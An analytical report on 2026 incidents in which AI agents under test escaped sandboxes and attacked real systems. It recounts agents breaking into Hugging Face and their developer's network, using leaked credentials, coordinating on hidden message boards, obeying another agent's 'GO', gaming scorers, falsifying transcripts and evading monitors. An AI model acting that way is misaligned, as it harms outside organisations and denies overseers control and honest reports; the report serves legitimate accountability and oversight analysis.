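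The committee would have needed staff for this work. Even with AI readers, METR and Redwood had struggled to cover one week of the agents' activity. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed Not For Private Gain's assessment, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee may borrow company staff without announcing it, but they would be helping to investigate their own employer.

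Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company they oversee, which gives them a reason to protect it. OpenAI's arrangement reduces this problem on paper, because the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. But D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board, so a harsh finding about its management could reflect badly on their own supervision. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule against weighing stockholders' interests in safety decisions, and cites the July incident among its reasons. The incident is weak evidence of a violation, because a safety failure does not show that any director put profit first.

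At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees' power lies mainly in choosing directors, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop a particular release, a power that is quicker to use after an incident. But the trustees are not directors themselves and have less reason to defend what the board approved. Neither arrangement requires the overseers to publish what they find.

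California's attorney general can learn more than the public can, partly through private meetings. OpenAI must provide the attorney general with the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and must report any material change in the committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of another of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year.

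OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose in that report how it had kept the committee informed of the incidents and what, if anything, the committee had done in response.

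## The technical report and what came out after it

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is 38 pages long. About two pages cover the weeks before the attack, five the break-in at Hugging Face and one what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems. Most of the rest is lessons, planned repairs and a timeline that gives times to the minute. A blog post OpenAI published the same day is shorter and, on a few points, more candid.

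### The plan of action

OpenAI grouped its repairs under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. For security, it now requires risky model-written code to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the code from the real machine. Two separate layers of network controls surround the virtual machine, so breaking one should not be enough to reach the internet. In training, OpenAI is making more use of automated graders that reward a model for stopping, or for reporting that a task is broken, when it cannot finish the task properly.

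A new rule about alerts is the change that would have mattered most in June. OpenAI is extending a system in which AI models check the reasoning and actions of other models for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, its on-call staff saw a genuine alert and let the test continue, which under the new rule would have required evidence that nothing was wrong.

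OpenAI wrote that this monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents were open about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the monitors it used for its review using what it learned from this incident, so their success here shows little about whether they would catch something unfamiliar. Before July, OpenAI already ran monitors of this kind on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

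After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. (It credits ChatGPT's setup in one passage and that of Codex, its coding product, in another.) This is reassuring for customers, but OpenAI tests research models without that setup to see what they can do, so the figure has little bearing on the next such test.

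Outsiders will find it hard to follow progress on the plan. OpenAI listed several unfinished items under the heading "Changes made", such as a tool for halting tests across the whole company, and gave no completion dates.

### What staff had noticed before the attack

At the Black Hat conference three weeks before the technical report, OpenAI had described the agents' message board and the July outage, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In the technical report, OpenAI added what its employees had seen at the time.

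In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and found agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI did not identify the team or explain what it did with the information. The June 27 alert came from a security tool that had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. By the time on-call staff let the run continue, responders had worked out that agents were using the package server to reach other systems as well as to post messages.

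Responders investigating the July 4 outage found an unauthorised user account and plugins that let agents run commands on the server. They treated this as a security flaw and rebuilt the server. On July 6, within 12 hours of the server coming back online, something on the network tried and failed three times to reach outside addresses through it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC.

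Over about six weeks, different groups of employees had each seen part of the problem, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board. Someone who had compared the May and June observations with the July damage might have realised that agents were cooperating to get out, and that closing their most recent route would not stop them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings and quoted OpenAI's concession in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, OpenAI wrote "should" instead, admitting fault and not just a missed opportunity. The difference may be accidental, but the weaker word is in the report, which lawyers and regulators are likely to read most closely.

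OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts since May. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file used an access token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. On May 26, other agents found six such tokens, which they used to create a repository. They also set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that relayed web requests, starting with a Google search. OpenAI wrote that this happened during unrelated research and that it had no evidence connecting it to the July attack. Even so, the agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials and an outside relay more than six weeks before they used both in the attack. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the May activity.

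### Causes in the training

METR and Redwood could not study how OpenAI had trained its models, so the public depends mainly on the company's own account of the training. OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, became much more common.

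OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent had to rebuild a piece of software by sending inputs to a hidden original and studying the outputs. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool to do it, so it made itself administrator of the machine and changed the record. A model that trains on enough cases like these learns that breaking out of the exercise is rewarded.

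The internal research model had also trained while the message board and the unintended route to the internet were open. OpenAI mentions this only in a clause about the agents that set up a new board on July 8, but it may be the most important causal finding in the report. It suggests that the lapses of May and June gave the model practice in the methods it later used. If staff had closed the board in late May, the model might have been less likely to build another.

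The test probably made matters worse. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though those made up only 22% of the test. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. These are correlations, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of impossible tasks, long runs and earlier training. To find out how much the practice mattered, it would have to train a comparable model without the board.

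Agents also adopted one another's goals. In the blog post, OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as permission. Some agents declined to join the attack, and some took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which fits the case of the hesitant agent well but would do less to restrain agents that were willing to attack without persuasion.

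### How OpenAI's claims changed

The table compares what OpenAI claimed on July 21 with its later accounts. The September column draws on MeriTalk's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. "Refined" means the original claim was broadly right but incomplete. "Newly disclosed" means OpenAI had not mentioned the matter on July 21.

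| Question | July 21 | Updates to August 5 | August 26 | September 25 and after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose models broke into Hugging Face? | OpenAI's | No change | Full chain of events | No change | Confirmed |
| Who detected it, and when? | OpenAI's security team "internally", and Hugging Face; no dates | First dates, in the Black Hat talk | Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16; OpenAI's alert of July 19 was about its own network; it made the link on July 20 | No change | Contradicted |
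| Which models acted? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model | The other model was an internal prototype | The internal model did most of it; another internal model joined in on OpenAI's network only | No change | Refined |
| What did the agents want? | Solutions to ExploitGym | No change | Solutions, and a way to satisfy the scorer | Misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks | Refined |
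| Did they coordinate? | Not mentioned | Yes, on message boards since May | Divided up work and gave one another orders | Also used public wiki pages as boards | Newly disclosed |
| Which other services did they use? | None mentioned | Four accounts on four services, and a few more in other tests | Details of two | Dozens of organisations notified, then more than 100 | Newly disclosed |
| What happened inside OpenAI's systems? | Agents moved between machines to reach the internet | They took over the package server and later attacked other systems | They controlled a research cluster and read 956 secrets | Agents had sent training and test data to outside services | Refined |
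| Did it affect users' data? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No effect on customer data | 53 cases of users' images posted online | Newly disclosed |
| Was anything else as severe? | Not mentioned | Nothing found | No change | Nothing found so far | Newly disclosed, and unchanged since |

The report flatly contradicts only the claim about detection, yet OpenAI left the original sentence on its incident page after August 26. It replaced the paragraph promising a technical report "in the coming weeks" with a dated link to its findings at the top of the page, so readers of the updated page cannot see that OpenAI made the promise.

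OpenAI gave two different explanations of the agents' motive on August 26. In the technical report, the longer and more detailed of its two publications that day, it wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which is close to its explanation of July 21. In the blog post, it explained that most agents already had the answer and were trying to satisfy the scorer, which is more accurate and much closer to what Wijk and colleagues concluded.

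OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol first on July 21, which gave the impression that a model anyone can use had played a leading part. The report describes a much smaller role. One of the model's agents repeated an attack that others had worked out, and other agents read or copied small amounts of private data. This correction suits OpenAI commercially, but METR and Redwood independently reached the same conclusion.

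The breach of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 looks worse in the timeline than in the main text. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they had full control of one of the machines underneath the package server, and they then created a new administrator account. They also set up connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI did not explain the delay. If staff had followed its new 30-minute rule that day, they would have stopped the agents about two hours before the secrets were read.

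### What the report left out

Fortune and the blogger thezvi criticised the report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and saying little about staff decisions. The first complaint is fair. In the technical report, OpenAI quotes one note that an agent left on the server and makes up another as an illustration. The blog post contains about 15 extracts from agents' reasoning, most a line or two long. OpenAI chose them, and readers cannot see what came before or after. For example, when one agent writes "We should not", readers have to take OpenAI's word that it stopped.

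OpenAI had some reason to withhold transcripts, because they contain working attack methods and other companies' credentials. It could have removed those and still published a few long passages, particularly from the hours when agents decided to target Hugging Face. Researchers could then have judged for themselves how much the agents understood about what they were doing.

The gap on staff decisions matters more. OpenAI did not explain the June 27 advice to let the test run. It also did not describe the person who approved the July 7 restart, or say whether that person knew about the message board. Readers need to know what the people in charge knew and what rules they were following, because OpenAI's promise of clearer escalation rules depends on a correct account of why the old ones failed. Readers don't need employees' names, and publishing them could make staff less willing to report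 mistakes.

The report was supposed to complete the account. It explains the agents' conduct in detail, but OpenAI has left this question about its own conduct to other work. It wrote in the introduction that it was "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. It said the results would inform further improvements, but it did not commit to publishing them or give a date.

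Two smaller omissions are odd because the information already existed. Neither of OpenAI's August publications gives the number of agents in the attack, so the widely quoted figures of 1,200 and 700 come from METR and Redwood. OpenAI had also mentioned four outside accounts on July 28, but the report leaves out the two that agents had only read from.

### The disclosures after August

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it had notified dozens of organisations about its models' activity during training and testing. Some of the websites involved belonged to governments, universities and public agencies. MeriTalk quoted OpenAI as saying this was partly because research tasks often send models to authoritative sources. The company generally withheld the organisations' names and left it to each one to go public. MeriTalk reported that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had identified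 the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission as among those affected.

OpenAI sorted the activity into categories. Most would be familiar to a security team, such as getting around access controls, using exposed credentials and injecting commands into websites. OpenAI coined the term "agent spam" for the rest, where agents post material on other people's sites. This may alter information there and leave the owners to clean up.

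The best-known example is the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). "Spam" reasonably describes the nuisance to the wiki's owners but not the risk, because agents were using the wiki to exchange information and ways out of their sandboxes, and a similar channel had made the attack on Hugging Face possible.

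OpenAI also said in its September update that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data out of the company while using outside services, before it introduced the safeguards described in August. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, OpenAI said that the vast majority of this data did not come from users, but that it had found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so the images would have been hard to find without the address, and the hosting companies had removed most of them.

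By early October, OpenAI had raised its count to more than 100 organisations. TechSpot noted that this figure covers notices sent by September 26, one day after OpenAI had described the total as "dozens". Either the company sent a large batch that weekend or "dozens" understated the total. The count is also a poor measure of the number of break-ins. OpenAI inflates it by sending notices even when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, and the count leaves out cases that OpenAI has yet to find because it is still looking.

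OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Reuters reported that OpenAI expected the review to take months. AI systems flag possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. This is probably the only practical way to search so many records, but nobody will notify an organisation whose case the AI systems miss.

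OpenAI is working backward month by month from the July attack, so organisations affected earlier may have to wait longest to hear about it. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not contact the authorities until September, but it told Hugging Face of its role in the July attack the same day it discovered the connection. Starting with the most recent runs makes sense if their records are the most likely to reveal damage that can still be limited. It also means that an organisation whose password leaked in the spring may keep using it for months.

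At the beginning of October, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most powerful models after another containment failure. By then, the company had also disclosed that a model had posted a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. OpenAI disclosed these problems sooner than it had in the summer, when outsiders often had to discover them first, and that is an improvement. But another containment failure about a month after the detailed August plan is a reason to judge that plan by its results.

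California also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's new work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may show whether the problems have continued, but it is not a second investigation of the July attack.

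### What counted as the incident

OpenAI could publish its technical report after 36 days because it had defined "the incident" narrowly, as the chain of events that led agents into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI included the breach of its own network but wrote that it was "not part of" that chain. It treated the use of Hugging Face accounts in May as unconnected, and it described other organisations only if agents had used their services to help with the attack. Under this definition, OpenAI had a nearly complete account on August 26.

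There were good reasons to report on the Hugging Face attack separately. Hugging Face and its users needed to know what had happened to them, and they should not have had to wait while OpenAI searched 50 petabytes for unrelated cases. The attack was also more severe than the others, and in early October OpenAI still had not found anything comparable.

The report's scope was defined by the victim, but the causes OpenAI identified were not specific to Hugging Face. Its training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and its sandboxes had let them reach the internet. Both would be expected to cause incidents elsewhere. Yet OpenAI wrote in the report that the attack was "an outlier scenario" resulting from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A month later it was notifying dozens of organisations. The attack was an outlier in its scale and severity, but the behaviour behind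 it was fairly common.

On the September page, OpenAI presented the attack as the most severe case in a wider pattern of misaligned behaviour. If the incident is defined as that whole pattern, the August report was an early, partial account, and the investigation was still open months later. The definition also affects what particular claims mean. OpenAI's August statement that "this activity" had no impact on customer data can be true of the July attack even though agents in its research environment had posted users' images online. Users who read the statement as a general assurance would have been wrong, and the report did not warn them against reading it that way.

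OpenAI could have prevented much of this confusion by opening the report with a paragraph listing the related activity it already knew about and had left out. On July 28 it had told the public that its models had entered a few accounts during other tests, but the August 26 report does not discuss that activity.

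## How other AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

Within 16 days of OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had acknowledged that AI agents in their own tests had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents both involved tests supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. All were smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but their disclosures give some idea of how much of OpenAI's timing was unavoidable.

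### Anthropic's first statement and its revision

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, that it started the search on July 23 and suspended all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but it had not yet managed to reach the third. Neither organisation had noticed anything, so these break-ins might never have come to light without the search.

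In each incident, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which required breaking into a machine and retrieving hidden data. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

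Anthropic ended the post with four contrasts between its incidents and OpenAI's. Two have held up: Anthropic found its incidents itself, and its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's broke out of a sandbox. The other two, which have not held up, were that Anthropic's incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude believed its targets were simulated, and that Anthropic's most recent model stopped once it recognised a real system.

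On September 9, 41 days after its first statement, Anthropic published a long assessment that revised both claims. Its researchers had used resampling, re-running the models from particular points in the original transcripts while changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

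Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It said that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis. That is only partly convincing, because the July post already contained a reason for doubt. Anthropic had reported there that Mythos 5 recognised that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea. The company could have published the same facts on the same day and left the question of belief open, but it chose the explanation more favourable to its product.

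In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had also deleted records.

A fourth incident occurred in January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs, and with them the incident, in August while gathering material for an external review by METR that had not yet begun. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

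On August 31, between the two main posts, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an update that was more careful than its first statement. The update named recklessness and motivated reasoning as likely problems, called the analysis preliminary and listed unanswered questions. It still referred to three incidents from July. Anthropic may not have found the fourth by then, or it may have been waiting until it had notified the people affected.

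On July 30, Anthropic also made a rare promise with a deadline, saying it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week. It announced the release in the September post. If no version came out earlier, Anthropic missed its deadline by 34 days. The transcript still gave researchers a record of a whole attack to study, and OpenAI had not published one.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

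Anthropic said on July 30 that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and announced a signed agreement on September 9. OpenAI had reached its agreement with METR eight days after its first statement, but Anthropic's terms were broader. METR will investigate all four incidents and can read transcripts from outside the periods when they happened. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

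METR has weeks longer for this review than the six days it spent at OpenAI, but its access to other transcripts probably matters more. The transcripts should let it check whether Claude had behaved in similar ways before. OpenAI had excluded the equivalent question from METR's review there.

According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

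Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will describe the scope, access and limits of its work.

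These terms mention incidents, so they presumably cover the investigation of the four incidents, but Anthropic presented them as part of a wider programme of risk assessment. They exclude customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged material could leave a large gap, because if Anthropic's lawyers commissioned their own inquiry into the break-ins, METR would probably not see it.

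Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only one internal document.

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected, which limits how far METR can challenge them in public.

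Reviewers with deeper access can learn more, but the company may then want to remove more from their report. In the incident investigation, an account of what Claude did to other organisations should be fairly easy to publish, because competitors would learn little from it about how to build a model. The company is more likely to object to findings about training, although these may best explain why Claude acted as it did. Anthropic looked for causes in training but did not identify a single root cause, so a second opinion would be useful.

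METR does not appear to have published the investigation yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that the November report was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents. If the eight weeks began on September 9, they ended on November 4. In late November, METR's list of updates included no report on Anthropic's incidents, but the list is incomplete and also omits METR's August report on OpenAI. The eight weeks were an initial period for the work, not a publication deadline, so it is hard to call the report late.

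### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. It gets access to them through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Country News. On July 28 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run of the test within an hour. The agents had begun their unsanctioned activity on July 25.

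AISI published its *Incident Report* and a technical report together on August 4, a week after the alert. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

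Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It admitted that it had not reconsidered this practice quickly enough as models improved. It already had a strong reason to do so, because the runs took place after OpenAI's statement of July 21. AISI also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. Errors in some prompts also made agents think they could not complete the task without going beyond its scope.

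AISI was more careful than Anthropic about what the agents believed. It wrote that the evidence was mixed and that it could not be certain when an agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's explanation, published five days earlier, was much more confident. Both organisations had about a week to investigate, so lack of time does not explain the difference. AISI had no model to sell, but it had a reputation to protect, and in the statement it described itself as a capable organisation with strong safety practices.

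The incident also shows how a company can make a reassuring claim by limiting what it covers. Anthropic wrote on September 9 that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence in its four incidents. The same post excluded AISI's incident, which Anthropic planned to assess later. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI attributed most of the activity to Mythos 5. A reader who remembered Anthropic's reassurance but not the exclusion would have too favourable a picture of the model.

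AISI intended to have METR review the incident and was still discussing the scope on August 4. It said it would share more as its investigation continued but gave no date. Neither a METR review nor a further AISI report appears to have been published.

### Meta and Irregular

Meta confirmed its incident only after a news outlet had reported it. According to The News, sources told The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems. Fortune (2026) dates The Information's report to Thursday, August 6, but Gold, writing for CNN, reports that Meta confirmed the break-in on Wednesday, August 5. It is unclear when the break-in happened, when Meta learned of it, or whether the company would have disclosed it without press coverage.

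Meta blamed Irregular for a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, and said the model exploited a security vulnerability at the other company. Ticong (2026) reported in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta had told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts. Meta does not appear to have published a fuller account since.

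Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, that it had not involved a sandbox escape, and that there were no open issues. Irregular was also working on a white paper. The News describes the paper as advice on containing and securely running cyber tests, while Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* describes it as a paper about the situation. Advice on running tests would help other testing companies, but it would not necessarily reveal how many of Irregular's clients were affected or for how long. Irregular gave no date for the paper, which does not appear to have been released.

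Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, nine or ten days before Meta's confirmation. If Irregular checked its other clients' tests promptly, Meta could have known about the break-in for a week before reporters asked. On August 4, OpenAI described a separate incident at Irregular. A supplier may not be free to discuss its clients' tests, so each client decides what to disclose. As a result, the public learned about problems at Irregular from its clients' separate statements, with no single account covering them all.

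### Comparing the cases

The table includes the Hugging Face attack for comparison. For that case, "discovery" means the day OpenAI learned of its own role. A dash means the information is unclear.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: first three incidents | Anthropic: fourth incident | AISI | Meta | OpenAI: Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | July 11–13 | From April | January | July 25–28 | — | — |
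| **Discovery** | July 20 | July 24 | August or early September | July 28 | — | — |
| **First statement** | July 21 | July 30 | September 9 | August 4 | August 5 or 6 | August 4 |
| **Event to discovery** | 9 days | Up to 3–4 months | At least 6 months | 3 days | — | — |
| **Discovery to first statement** | 1 day | 6 days | At most 39 days | 7 days | — | — |
| **Who spoke first** | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Anthropic | AISI | The Information | OpenAI |
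| **Outside review** | METR and Redwood; fixed questions, with redactions | METR; broad access, with redactions | Same METR investigation | METR intended; scope unsettled on August 4 | None known | — |
| **Further report promised** | Yes, without a date | Transcript within a week; analysis "in the coming weeks" | METR's findings, without a date | More details, without a date | Yes, without a date | — |
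| **Did it appear?** | After 36 days | Both by day 41; METR's report not known | None known | Technical report on day 0; nothing later known | None known | — |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI usually disclosed incidents within about a week of learning what had happened, but discovering them took anywhere from three days to more than six months. A disclosure deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore do little to shorten the longest delays, which occurred because nobody checked the records.

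AISI released a technical report immediately, while OpenAI and Anthropic took five or six weeks to publish their detailed accounts. This was partly a matter of scale, since AISI had 122 runs to check, whereas OpenAI had to reconstruct the joint work of hundreds of agents. But Anthropic's three incidents involved only six runs, and it spent most of the extra time on experiments to find out why the models had behaved as they did. AISI largely separated its account of events from the explanation of behaviour, which let readers learn what had happened sooner.

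METR is the actual or intended reviewer in every publicly known outside review of these incidents. Having one reviewer makes the reviews easier to compare, but it leaves three organisations relying on the judgement and staff of one nonprofit. METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before it took on the incidents. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, which gives it money to expand, but more money would not provide a second opinion if METR misread the evidence.

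These cases are too few and too closely connected to rank the companies by openness. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and Anthropic's and Meta's incidents had the same cause at the same supplier. All the first statements except the one about Anthropic's fourth incident came out in just over two weeks, when reporters were already looking for similar stories, so they don't show how the companies would behave with less press attention.

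The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of safety. Anthropic reported more break-ins partly because it looked for them, and it found the fourth only after its first search had seemed complete. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have checked. The cases also cannot show whether outside review makes a company more candid, because the companies that invited METR in may already have been more willing to disclose.

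## What the law requires, by when, and to whom

AI developers largely decided for themselves when to disclose the incidents of 2026 and what to include. Several laws require companies to report some incidents to a government body, with first deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. These laws imposed few clear requirements on OpenAI in July 2026. California officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, New York's law had not yet taken effect, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers tests of an unreleased model.

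### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. This includes models that nobody outside the company can use.

The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to the text on CounselStack, four kinds of incident count:

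1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

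A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as an autonomous cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. The July attack involved both, but its known damage was far below those thresholds.

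The incident report that SB 53 requires can be very short. Under the law's reporting section, also on CounselStack, it must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

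### Whether California's law covered the attack

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His conclusion is hard to dispute for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was injured and the damage was limited.

Some descriptions of the law had suggested otherwise. A California State Senate press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* also mentioned autonomous cyberattacks. Both left out the conditions about injury and damage, so readers could reasonably have expected OpenAI to owe the state a report.

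The fourth kind is more arguable because it requires no injury. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the view that this expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. It was not designed to find out whether agents would falsify their own transcripts, as METR and Redwood found dozens of them doing.

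One argument for a duty to report is that these agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the false entries were small tests aimed at an automated scorer and did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger because the law sets a high threshold for that risk, but the exclusion for evaluations does not settle the matter.

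Snow also gave his view 16 days before the public learned about the falsified records. METR and Redwood had not yet discovered them, and Cal OES may not have known about them either. If OpenAI also learned of them only in mid-August, and if they counted as a critical safety incident, the 15-day period would have started then.

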